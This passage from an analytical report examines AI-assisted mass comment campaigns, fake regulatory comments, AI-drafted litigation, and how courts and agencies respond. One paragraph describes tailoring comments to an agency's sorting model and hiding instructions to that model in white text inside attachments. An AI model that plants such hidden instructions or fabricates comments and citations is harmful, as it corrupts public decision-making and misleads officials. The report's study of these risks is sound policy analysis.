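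That is at least 12 percent of the emails examined, a higher proven rate of misattribution than in Southern California. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, implies that none of the 85 came from concerned residents, but the *Chronicle*'s count does not establish this. Green also found that Chevron, which owns a refinery in the area, gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. But the *Chronicle* had exposed the emails in March, before that quarter began. The money may show that Chevron approved of the council's wider campaign, but it is weak evidence that Chevron paid for the forged emails.

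The board knew about the forgeries when it met in May 2026 and decided to move forward with the water-heater rule. Evergreen Action's *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026) celebrated the decision as a rebuke to the industry's campaign. The board's chair later recalled that members had "raised real questions about cost and implementation" at that meeting. In September the board adopted the Bay Area Air District's *Socioeconomic Impact Analysis Policy* (2026). In November it delayed the water-heater rule by a year, to January 2028, and added exemptions for owners with low incomes, cramped homes or old wiring, according to the district's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026). CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters gives Bay Area homeowners* (2026) reported that the exemptions could cover up to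 half of the owners who replace a heater.

The campaign's sponsors therefore got some of what they wanted, but probably not because of the emails. The board voted 16 to 1 for the delay eight months after the newspaper had discredited the campaign, and the watchdog obtained only 85 emails. State law also already required the district to consider the economic effects of its rules, so a policy on the subject is not clearly a concession. Unless many more emails were sent, worries about cost explain the outcome better than the campaign does.

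The two districts' boards considered similar rules and heard similar complaints about cost. Southern California's board received more than 20,000 emails, while the Bay Area's faced a campaign of unknown but apparently much smaller size. Both retreated, although the Bay Area kept its rule and Southern California did not. This rough comparison is weak evidence that the politics of expensive water heaters could produce a retreat without a mass email campaign. It can't show how much further the emails pushed the southern board, which a federal prosecutor was also threatening to sue.

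In North Carolina, where CiviClick emails supported a gas pipeline, the deception failed because two county commissioners wrote back to people they took for constituents. Takemura recounts that these people had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Kreps and Kriner had counted such replies as a sign that legislators found a letter credible, but when a letter carries a real person's name and address, replying is also an easy way to check whether that person sent it.

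### The net neutrality comments of 2017

The Federal Communications Commission received roughly 22 million comments in its 2017 consultation on repealing its net neutrality rules. According to QOSHE, around 18 million of them were fake, far more than the million or so that observers had at first attributed to software.

The New York Attorney General's office spent four years tracing the comments and published its findings in 2021. It found that the country's largest broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal, which spent $4.2 million generating and submitting more than 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers, usually by offering gift cards or entry in a prize draw. These companies were supposed to ask people whether they wanted to comment, but several invented the answers and attached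 them to names they already held. The office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but it criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs.

Fake comments were also filed in favour of net neutrality. A 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of them, using software that made up names and addresses.

The commission learned of the problem while the docket was still open, because people began finding their names on comments they had not written. It did little to investigate, and in November 2017 the New York Attorney General complained publicly that it had ignored requests for its records. The next month the commission voted three to two to repeal the rules.

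The fake comments probably did not change that vote. Millions were filed on each side, and the commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, had already voted against the original rules in 2015. He also announced the plan to repeal them before the comment period began. The commission said it considered the substance of comments, not their number. The fake comments mainly harmed everyone else who had written, because officials and journalists could no longer use the docket to learn what the public thought.

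Three lead generators paid a total of $4.4 million in penalties in 2021, and three more paid $615,000 in 2023. The penalties also covered fake comments and messages in other campaigns. The broadband companies paid nothing. Clients have little reason to stop when they can hire a contractor, avoid asking about its methods and leave it to pay any fine. AI could help such clients do some of this work in-house, but they would then have no contractor to take the blame.

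The campaign's organisers needed names far more than text, since one template could already serve for thousands of comments in 2017. The industry's 50 cents mainly bought the appearance of a real person's consent. A language model can't supply that consent, though it can remove the repeated wording that helped analysts notice the 2017 fabrications. Investigators identified the culprits from evidence that was harder to disguise, including invoices, server records and the testimony of people whose names had been used. They needed legal powers to get much of it, and an air district that emails 172 people and waits for replies has no such powers.

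### An insurer sues OpenAI

The campaigns above were meant to look as if many people were taking part. *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, concerns one woman's use of a chatbot. According to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*, she claimed long-term disability benefits through her employer in 2019 and received them in 2021, but later lost her eligibility. She hired lawyers, sued in 2022 and settled in 2024.

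A former Nippon Life beneficiary wanted to undo her settlement with the insurer. Jiji Press' *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI over Legal Advice to Ex-Beneficiary* (2026) reports the insurer's allegation that she asked ChatGPT for advice and used it to develop legal arguments and draft documents for reopening the case. The court refused to reopen it. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT helped her break the settlement and flood the docket with meritless filings, and that OpenAI was in effect practising law without a licence.

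OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It also said the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

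OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer is not enough by itself, because laws against unlicensed practice exist to stop non-lawyers from practising. OpenAI must also argue that software that drafts text for a user isn't practising law. Its argument about misuse is stronger, because ChatGPT was working for the claimant, who chose to file each document and signed it. Judges have long held litigants responsible for what they file, however it was written.

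A human lawyer would probably have turned her away. Lawyers can be punished for filing meritless motions, and most would tell a client that a signed settlement is very hard to undo. A chatbot that does whatever the user asks has no law licence to lose, and if its developer isn't responsible either, the only restraint left is a sanction on the user. A fine does little to deter someone who can't pay it. Meanwhile, her opponent pays a lawyer to answer every motion.

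If the insurer wins, developers might make their chatbots refuse to draft any legal document, and the Arkansas homeowner with the unbuilt bathroom would then lose help with a good claim. A narrower duty, such as warning users that a settlement is usually final, would do less harm, but a determined user could ignore the warning.

The filings did not change the outcome, since the court left the settlement in place. The damage Nippon Life describes is the expense of responding, most of which the court does not bear. The case resembles the nuisance suits in Rosenberg and Shavell's model, except that the insurer apparently refused to pay to make the filings stop. The account of how much was filed comes from Nippon Life, which is seeking compensation, so it needs checking against the docket. It is also unclear how much of the volume ChatGPT caused, since people without lawyers were refiling lost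 cases long before chatbots, some of them for years.

### Scientology and the tax agency

A major American example of litigation by volume came decades before AI. After the IRS withdrew the Church of Scientology's tax exemption in 1967, the church spent the next 26 years trying to get it back. The church and its members brought more than 2,000 lawsuits against the agency, most of them by individual members seeking to deduct payments for religious training from their taxable income. The agency won the most important of these disputes in 1989, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Hernandez v. Commissioner* that such payments were not deductible.

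In October 1993 the IRS restored the Church of Scientology's tax exemption. Under a confidential agreement that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 1997, the church paid $12.5 million and both sides ended their litigation. At first glance, the IRS seems to have given in to a flood of lawsuits that it had mostly been winning.

The IRS's decision may have had other causes. The *New York Times* reporter Douglas Frantz found in 1997 that the church had also used private investigators to look into the lives of IRS officials, and that the agency's commissioner had set up a special group to negotiate, bypassing the staff who normally handled exemptions. IRS officials told Frantz that the church's tactics had not affected the decision, which they said was based on an extensive inquiry into its finances and structure. They may have been right, since the church had reorganised itself in the 1980s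 and the agency had more documents to examine than before. An agency could also sensibly settle a dispute that was expensive to continue, even if it expected to win.

These explanations are compatible, and the agreement doesn't show how much each contributed. But the lawsuits clearly gave the church something to bargain with. If an agency settles partly to be rid of 2,000 cases, the number of cases has affected its decision, even if it also believes the settlement is fair.

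AI would have saved the church a lot in legal fees, but the church would still have needed members who had their own tax bills to dispute and were willing to take part. Few organisations have thousands of such people, although a trade association or a large online community might. The immigrants who sued in Vermont found one another without any organisation.

### Why the known cases mislead

Most of the recent campaigns became known through mistakes. Klink boasted about the Southern California campaign in a sponsored article, and somebody thanked Nastri for opposing his own rule. In North Carolina, the senders used the names of people whom commissioners could write to. More careful organizers would get real consent, word each message differently and tell nobody afterwards. Newspapers might never report their campaign, so the known campaigns are probably clumsier than the unknown ones and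 may be less effective.

The known cases depend partly on who investigates. Environmental groups lost the vote in Southern California and had good reason to investigate the winners, so most of the recent examples involve the gas industry. Those examples are weak evidence of how often other industries, or environmental groups themselves, use the same platforms. A prosecutor who examined both sides of the 2017 net neutrality docket found millions of fake comments on each. People also tend to notice a flood of messages when the decision goes against them. Reporters may leave out many failures, because a campaign that sent 20,000 emails and still lost would make a much less interesting story.

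None of these accounts shows what would have happened without the mass messages. An investigator can establish that a letter was forged by asking the person whose name is on it, but can't observe how the board would have voted without the letters. The closest substitute would be a record of how members meant to vote before the emails arrived, perhaps in messages to their staff. Southern California's campaign came in two rounds, so notes from before, between and after them could show whether any member changed position.

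## How institutions have responded, and with what effect

Tracing who sent a message is slow, so most institutions have tried to manage the volume instead, largely with procedures older than chatbots. Some apply before anyone reads the document and others only afterwards. Applying a procedure earlier saves more work, but the institution then knows less about whether the claim has merit.

### Fees, bans and page limits

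The federal fee for opening a civil case stayed at about $400 while pro se suits nearly doubled. The fee didn't prevent that growth, though it may have limited it. Courts waive the fee for people who cannot pay, which keeps courts open to the poor but also lets a persistent litigant with no money file for free. A higher fee would fall hardest on people who earn slightly too much for a waiver and have a claim worth perhaps $2,000. It would do little to limit extra motions in an open case, which generally carry no new fee.

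Courts reserve pre-filing orders and outright bans for people who have already abused the process. In November 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal banned a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction from making any more pro se filings in his case. According to Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, he had allegedly flooded a trial court with documents, many of them generated by AI. A ban like this should stop one person's filings, but only after the court has had to handle a large number of them. Bans can do almost nothing about the growth in pro se suits, because most of it comes from people who each bring one case.

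Page limits control the length of each document, and length was AI's advantage over the champion debaters. The limits used to be hardest on people without lawyers, because writing briefly takes skill. A chatbot can now cut a draft to length in seconds, so the limits have probably become fairer. But they don't restrict how many people file, and someone limited to ten pages per motion may still file ten motions. An agency that limited the length of comments would also run a legal risk, because a company could later argue that the limit had kept it from raising a significant objection.

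### The comment counter on regulations.gov

Until September 2026, the federal comment website made it easy to fake mass participation without writing anything. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, where the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

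The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. It did not correct the old totals, including the half a million comments that newspapers reported for the White House's grants proposal. Marcum and Haddad put the true number at just over 164,000, about a third of the published figure. Reading the real comments by hand before October would have taken about 30 people, rather than the 90 implied by the published figure.

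Marcum and Haddad also compared the number of comments received with the number posted for 300 randomly chosen proposals. Most matched closely, but a maintenance order for one aircraft model had 656,575 comments listed as received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that anyone had inflated the figure, though they could think of no other explanation. Closing the loophole did very little harm to honest commenters. A group's document with 5,000 signatures now counts as one submission, but agencies are supposed to weigh the content of comments rather than their number.

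### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

A bill in Congress would go further and make agencies check who, or what, is submitting a comment. Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), and the Oversight Committee's chairman, James Comer, offered a replacement text in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). The replacement has these provisions:

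| Provision | What it requires | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Human check | Agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible", at the time of submission, that a human being submitted each electronic comment | 18 months to update websites |
| Labels | Agencies decide, where practicable, whether a comment is a mass comment, and label public copies so that people and software can tell | 18 months to update websites |
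| Central guidance | The White House budget office recommends ways to check for humans, to spot and label mass comments, and to use new technology for public participation | 240 days |
| Agency policies | Each agency adopts a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments, and publishes it within 60 days where practicable | One year |
| Audit | GAO reports on how to identify computer-generated comments, their effects, who uses them, and how common they are and will be five years later | Two years |
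| Safeguard | Nothing in the Act affects how an agency considers a mass comment | |

The bill also states that it is not meant to discourage mass comments, which it calls a vital part of the process.

The original text would have let an agency publish one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. Comer's version drops that option, so if an agency wrongly classed a comment as a copy, the comment would be mislabeled but still public.

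The committee approved an amended bill on 22 July 2026, presumably in Comer's version. According to Legis1, the vote split along party lines, with 24 Republicans in favour and 19 Democrats against. Higgins said in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that changes to the text had addressed the minority's concerns, but the vote does not support that claim. LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) lists the committee vote as the latest action, so the bill is not law and has had no effect to measure. FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) records that a 2024 version passed the House by voice vote but got no further than the Senate's calendar that December.

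Captchas, puzzles meant to tell people from software, would stop some abuses much better than others. If each took ten seconds to solve, the student who filed 7.7 million fake net neutrality comments in 2017 would have needed more than ten years of full-time work to solve one for each comment. But the broadband industry's campaign could have hired people at $15 an hour to solve them, adding about four cents to the 50 cents each comment already cost. Software can also leave just the captchas to people. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collected comments for research by downloading files from regulations.gov and asking a person to solve the captchas.

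Even a perfect check would show only that a person submitted the comment, not that a person wrote it or that the person named on it had agreed. Most of the AI-aided requests in RadicalxChange's 84 cases would pass, because a human sent them. But a scientific society that collects its members' comments and files them automatically might fail, even if every member had consented.

The bill separately defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software. It requires agencies to have a policy on these comments, but not to identify or label them. Omitting such a requirement seems sensible while AI-text detectors make so many errors.

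### What counts as a mass comment

Under the bill, only mass comments get a label. It defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of many "identical, or substantively identical, comments" from different signatories. This definition fits form letters better than the comments a language model can now write.

Software that groups comments usually compares their wording. MinHash, a common method that Spangher and colleagues used, typically breaks each text into short runs of words and estimates what share of those runs two texts have in common. The sentences "This rule will raise heating bills for families like mine" and "Households such as ours would pay more to stay warm" make the same objection but share no words, so the software would treat them as unrelated.

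An agency could reasonably call those two sentences "substantively identical", and a language model could group them by meaning. But the model would also group them with letters from thousands of people who had independently worried about their heating costs. The bill's definition covers only organised submissions, and agencies can't tell from the text alone whether a submission was organised. They would need other evidence, such as a shared sending address or a campaign's web page.

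A campaign could also escape the definition by varying the substance of its comments. Its AI might write one about pensioners' bills, another about old wiring and a third about an error in the agency's cost survey. These comments are not "substantively identical" on any reading, and they take agencies the most work to handle because each may need its own answer. The label would therefore work best on the comments that agencies already find easiest to spot.

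### Grouping, sanctions and certificates

Grouping identical comments saves agencies a great deal of work. The Environmental Protection Agency posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Its proposal on which waters federal law protects drew 121,798 comments by October 2026, and the agency posted 2,095, including 47 that each represent a mass campaign. Marcum and Haddad think these campaigns explain much of the gap. If they explain nearly all of it, grouping reduced the number of items to review by about 98 percent. Not every agency routinely uses grouping tools, and the Treasury refused to adopt the procedures that GAO recommended for mass comments.

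Courts have responded most visibly by punishing invented citations. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 AI hallucinations and referred him to the state bar for discipline, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. Canadian courts have made lawyers pay costs for similar conduct. One of the decisions cited in a legal note on Mondaq held that the person using the tool remains responsible.

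Judges tend to be more lenient with people who have no lawyer. A substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, suing his school district over his removal, filed an AI-assisted motion that cited fictitious cases. The district asked for $7,000 to cover its time. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge fined him $500 and warned of a harsher penalty next time. The district therefore bore at least $6,500 of the cost it claimed. A $500 fine may be a serious expense for a substitute teacher but would be negligible for a large company, so fixed sums are a poor way to deter wealthier abusers.

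It is hard to tell from the growing number of rulings on fake citations whether penalties deter people from submitting them, because AI use was also growing and judges may have become better at noticing the fakes.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims and condominium disputes, prohibits parties from citing non-existent cases or submitting fabricated evidence. Sookman (2026) describes a decision that gave no weight to arguments based on such cases. This simpler remedy takes the tribunal little time, and a person with an otherwise good claim loses only the false argument, but the other side still has to discover that the cases are fake.

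Other courts try to get citations checked before filing. In 2026 the Florida Supreme Court adopted a rule under which lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that what they cite exists and is accurate, or face sanctions (LaGrone 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). This is more useful than requiring people to disclose whether they used AI, because disclosure doesn't tell a judge whether a citation is right. Certifying is harder for litigants without lawyers, who may not know how to look up a case. Ontario has a similar requirement. Law360 Canada's *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts* describes a brief that lacked the certificate. The judge found the omission deliberate and did not rely on the brief.

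None of these measures would do much about volume. As AI gets better at checking sources, a litigant could file 50 accurate, certified and irrelevant documents. In September 2026, the same Florida appeals court that later banned the disbarred lawyer complained of irrelevance in a family lawyer's motion. It called the motion frivolous and warned that "busy courts can drown in a flood of filings" (Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). The judges attributed the prose to AI, which the lawyer denied. They gave her a chance to explain herself, and she responded with 82 pages (Colliander (2026), in *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp”*). In October the court referred her to the Florida Bar. It didn't have to decide whether AI wrote the motion, because a frivolous filing breaks the rules either way.

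### Permission not to answer everything

A court can also save time by explaining less. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in a case where a man without a lawyer had used AI to prepare his submissions. Griffin wrote that judges "will not always have time to explain at length" why an AI-generated argument is baseless (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Griffin did not identify any specific AI errors in this case, but was concerned about a trend towards long, aggressive and sometimes incomprehensible documents, and suspected that AI had generated at least some of them.

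Short dismissals save judges writing time but not much reading time, since a judge must still read an argument to see that it's baseless. The losing party may also not understand what was wrong with their case, and a chatbot will readily help them appeal or file again.

American agencies already leave many comments unanswered. Spangher and colleagues grouped ten years of comments to 44 agencies into clusters, each containing a comment and its near-copies. They estimate that between 27 and 87 percent of clusters receive a response, depending on the agency. The law says agencies need not respond to comments that are not significant, but a court could strike down a rule if the agency misjudges a comment's significance.

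British public bodies have clearer permission to refuse information requests. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds. AI can write a request in seconds, while finding the documents may take days. In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published guidance on handling AI-written requests, without changing anyone's legal duties. *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) explains that staff had reported more requests, and more complex ones, including some that misquoted the law.

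The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* tells authorities that a request is not invalid merely because AI wrote it or because it cites a decision that does not exist. They may refuse a request if answering it would cost more than a legal limit, but they must then help the requester narrow it. They may also consider refusing requests that are excessively burdensome, that repeat earlier ones or that are intended only to disrupt. Another ground for refusal is that a group is using AI to send "a high volume of related requests as part of a ...".

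"Related" is a much broader test than the American bill's "substantively identical", and rewording each request would not get around it. Errors are also more serious, because the authority can refuse to answer instead of just adding a label. Twenty neighbours who separately ask about the same incinerator could look like a campaign, especially if the same chatbot helped them all.

The ICO also wrote a notice that authorities can put on their websites, asking people to check that an AI-drafted request is short, accurate and limited to what they want. The Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Using AI to help draft information requests* (2026) reproduces it. The notice burdens requesters very little, but the ICO gave no figures on how many requests AI had added or how much a notice might help. An authority could test the notice's effect by comparing the length of requests before and after posting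 it. The ICO has also published guidance for people who use AI to make requests, according to *New ICO guidance* (2026) by mySociety, a civic technology charity. mySociety wants contacting government to be easy, but it acknowledges that the sudden increase in requests has burdened authorities.

### Whom the barriers stop

Judges and defendants argue that an unlimited right to file harms other people who need the court. When a judge spends an hour on an incoherent 80-page motion, a tenant or an injured worker, who may have no lawyer either, loses that time. Griffin made a version of this argument, describing judges as "a limited human resource" who must serve the broader public. Lawyers who represent employers told Bloomberg Government that workers representing themselves use AI to produce large volumes of filings and complex demands for documents, which prolongs cases and makes them more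 expensive to settle. These lawyers' clients have a stake in the issue, but their account is plausible and matches the nuisance-suit model.

Advocates of wider access to justice respond that the old system was less burdened partly because it kept people out. The World Justice Project ranks the United States 112th of 143 countries for how accessible and affordable its civil courts are. Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, has seen better complaints and better-informed replies from litigants without lawyers, but also citations to invented cases. A new fee or a complicated certificate could exclude the people AI has just helped to take part, while a company with lawyers would easily comply.

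Whether higher fees and page limits do more good than harm depends largely on how many of the additional claims have merit, which can't be determined from the court records. If 20 of every 100 new suits have merit and a higher fee discourages half of all plaintiffs, the court avoids 40 bad suits but loses 10 good ones. Page limits also apply equally to good and bad suits. Sanctions and pre-filing orders are fairer because they depend on what someone has done, but they come after the judge and the other side have already dealt with the bad filings. When a first-time litigant cites a fake case by honest mistake, disregarding the citation and explaining why seems better than a fine. Repeat offenders and well-funded parties deserve much less leniency.

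More capacity would avoid some of this conflict. The queueing model implies that even a small increase can sharply shorten delays at a court that is nearly full. Taxpayers would pay for it, and everyone in the queue would benefit. But Congress has been slow to add judgeships, and Caputo notes that a February 2025 executive order required federal agencies to prepare large staff cuts. Mach quotes a lawyer who said that British Columbia's courts already had too few judges to hear each day's applications, and that AI was only one of several causes.

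### Reading with AI

Courts and agencies have looked to software for some of the extra capacity they need. Saxena reports that Florida offers a multilingual chatbot that guides people without lawyers through filing. This should make their papers easier to process, but it may also lead more people to file.

Judges' own experience with AI is mixed. Only about 15 of 135 San Diego County judges responded to a survey. Several who had tried AI gave up after it produced inaccurate information, but with so few responses, this is weak evidence about the rest. A California appeals court has also reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied, a duty that would still apply if a judge used an AI summary.

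US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, and Spangher and colleagues count at least seven agencies that use it to help analyse comments. If an agency receives more comments than its staff can read, the software that sorts them affects whose arguments the staff see. A model that handled some groups' comments worse than others' could give other groups undue influence without anyone intending it.

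*DOCKET*, published in November 2026, offers indirect evidence on this risk. The researchers asked five language models how each of 558 proposed rules should change, then compared the answers with real comments. Between 18 and 30 percent of the models' claims matched a point in the human comments, though some special prompts raised the share slightly. On points that both a model and a real commenter had raised, GPT-4o mini took the same side as government commenters 68 percent of the time, but the same side as labour unions only 38 percent. Humans who commented on the same proposals agreed with one another about 75 percent of the time.

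The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model tested, which agreed with industry 68 percent of the time and with unions 61 percent. All five models were released before 2026, so newer ones may do better. The unions' positions also explain part of the gap, since other human commenters disagreed with them relatively often too. Telling a model to write as a union member did not solve the problem, because it changed the model's position more than its arguments.

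The models' comments also read like those of officials. About 60 percent of GPT-5 mini's points concerned procedure, compared with 16 percent of the human ones, and under 1 percent drew on personal experience, compared with 6 percent. Spangher and colleagues worry that such a model would summarise a hundred thousand comments as if a typical lawyer had written them. But they tested models on writing comments, and a model that would never produce a nurse's safety objection may still recognise it when reading. A more direct test would insert the same objection into comments from a union and from a trade association, and measure how often it appeared in the summary.

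The researchers' own sorting is more direct evidence of how comments get lost. Their software could use only about 71 percent of the 42.3 million comments they collected, because some files were unreachable or unreadable. The usable share ranged from 43 percent at one agency to more than 95 percent at others. A detailed submission in a badly scanned attachment could be lost before a model processed it. The system also processed only one representative comment from each cluster, so if a mother added a paragraph about her son's asthma to a form letter, the software might never process it.

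Its accuracy varied as well. On the net neutrality proposal, the system found 88 percent of about 1,200 links an earlier researcher had traced between comments and official responses. One component worked fairly well on comments to the aviation and workplace safety agencies but almost completely failed for six others, including the food and drug regulator. The scores for those six are rough because each is based on at most 25 true matches. Even so, an agency would be unwise to rely on a tool that worked well elsewhere without testing it on its own comments.

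### Writing for the sorting model

Anyone who knows or can guess how an agency's software sorts comments can tailor comments to it. A campaign could use AI to draft 12 versions of an objection, run them through a model similar to the agency's, and submit the version it rates most significant. Hackenburg and colleagues used much the same method to choose chatbot replies that would persuade people. If the agency's model gives higher ratings to comments with statutory references and figures, an AI can easily add them, while a resident's plain letter about headaches would rank near the bottom. A dishonest sender could also hide instructions to the model in white text in an attachment.

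Spangher and colleagues point out that AI comments that sound more like real ones may also pass more of the filters agencies use against campaigns. The models they tested already imitated the style of human comments much better than the substance.

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a public file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, test results and versions. A significant change to a model would require new procedure, and courts would give more deference to agencies that have audited their tools. Outsiders need the information in the file to find out whether the software neglects unions or individuals, but a lobbyist could use some of it to get past the software. An agency could publish its test results and keep its exact instructions to the model confidential, although a well-funded submitter could still learn a lot by trial and error.

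Staff can catch some of the software's errors by reading a random sample of the comments it sets aside. Suppose it classes 40,000 comments as repetitive, and staff read 300 of them at random without finding a new point. They can then be about 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the 40,000 contain one. That suggests the software is generally accurate, but it could still have set aside up to 400 comments that deserved an answer, and in the ozone case a single comment may have been enough to stop the rule.

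## From present tools to superhuman systems that obey their users

The AI systems in the campaigns and lawsuits so far make frequent mistakes, and most of their users act alone. Some writers worry more about a later stage, when a rich principal commands systems that rarely err and do whatever it asks. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system does any lawful task its principal sets.
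2. Its legal and persuasive work is better than that of the best humans.
3. It runs in thousands of copies.
4. The law permits each thing it does.
5. The principal can therefore outwork or outargue the institutions that should check it.

The conclusion also requires that nobody with a comparable system opposes the principal or helps the institution. And the decision must depend on the kind of work the system does, such as writing briefs, rather than on something that work can't supply, such as committee votes.

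### What models refuse to write

This scenario assumes that the system obeys its principal. If it refused to write deceptive persuasion, invented comments or abusive filings, the principal would again need people willing to do the work, and a junior lawyer who dislikes a motion can refuse to draft it, resign or talk to a reporter.

Models refuse legal work less often than they used to. US states forbid anyone without a law licence to apply the law to another person's situation. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, collected 65 cases in which courts had found a breach of that rule, in areas such as immigration, foreclosure and family law. They rewrote the facts of each case as a user's story, added three requests for the help the court had ruled out, and sent them to 23 models released since 2023. Of the 26,910 responses,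 58.4 percent contained advice reserved for lawyers.

Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, gave far less of this advice than Claude Fable 5, from 2026. Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten the principles it trains its models on. In the 2023 version, it told the model to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer. In the 2026 version, it says the model can be like a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Anthropic chose this change and could reverse it.

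But reversing it would mostly stop people without lawyers, since a company's own lawyers may use whatever tools they like. Still, the attorneys who reviewed a sample of the answers for Escher and colleagues found some dangerous, often because the chatbot had not asked for essential facts.

Models seldom refuse political writing either. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), refusal rates for five leading models ranged from 1 percent for GPT-5.5 to 10 percent for Grok 4.3. When a user wanted only one side, the models added a caveat or counterargument in 27 to 42 percent of cases. The paper counted a refusal as a fault, so these rates are weak evidence of how models handle dishonest requests.

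Of the tasks researchers have tested, academic fraud is the closest to fabricating a filing. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that GPT-5 refused or redirected every fraudulent request when asked only once, but did less well in longer exchanges. Grok-4 at one point wrote a machine learning paper with made-up results. On election integrity, Anthropic reports fewer failed and borderline responses from Claude Opus 5 than from the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also tests whether its models can run a whole influence campaign on simulated social media, including one to discourage people from voting. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* explains that this test uses a version of the model with reduced training against harm, so it measures the model's ability to run a campaign and not its willingness.

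Nobody seems to have published a test of whether current models will write 500 comments under invented names, or a motion meant only to make the other side pay for a reply. Such a test would be cheap to run. The most useful version would make each request twice, once with the purpose stated and once split into innocent-looking pieces, because users who are refused will soon learn to leave the purpose out.

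Refusals also work only if nearly every capable system refuses, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can train it not to. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examines whether such models can keep up assigned political personas without supervision, an ability that a campaign of invented constituents would need.

### How good the legal work is

There is fairly direct evidence of superhuman persuasion in one setting, text conversations with the public, where AI outperformed champion debaters by producing more in the same time. The evidence for legal work is more mixed and is changing quickly.

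Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, gave AI agents research questions written by practising attorneys, with tools for searching case law and the web. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every element the attorneys considered necessary and its sources passed a check. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, answering 42.9 percent of 413 questions correctly. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led on a 208-question subset with 55.8 percent, 12 points above Opus 4.8 (Vals AI, *Legal Research Bench*, 2026). Three other models each answered one fewer question correctly than Gemini.

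Every model in the original study did worse on questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities, with an average score of 20 percent on those and 30 percent on the rest. Conflicting authority is common in disputes worth litigating, so the overall score probably overstates how well the models would litigate.

Producing finished legal documents is harder still. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* sets 120 tasks, such as reviewing the contracts of a company that someone wants to buy. The highest scorer is a November version of Astra for Law, which OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presented in September as a foundation for law firms' own AI tools. It met 94.4 percent of the graders' criteria, but only 20.8 percent of its work met every criterion and contained no serious fabrication.

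That gap could close fast. If a task has 27 requirements and an agent has a 94.4 percent chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all of them 21 percent of the time. Raising the chance per requirement to 99 percent brings that to 76 percent. Progress on reducing fabrication is less even. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in invented citations from one GPT model to the next. Artificial Analysis found about three serious fabrications per hundred tasks for Astra for Law, but 75 per hundred for Claude Fable 5.2.

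Neither benchmark shows how human lawyers would score under the same strict marking, so a score of 56 percent could be above or below a good associate's. In an older comparison that included lawyers, Vals AI (2025), AI products outscored them on 150 of 200 research questions, by an average of 31 points on those 150. The lawyers still led in about a third of question categories, including distinguishing similar precedents, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

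In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions typical of a first-year contracts course and compared their colleagues' answers with AI answers, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's answer in 75 percent of 2,918 comparisons, and flagged 3.5 percent of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12 percent of human ones. The AI tools were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM (ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*), and newer models have since overtaken them. The study tested explaining doctrine to students, which is very different from winning a case.

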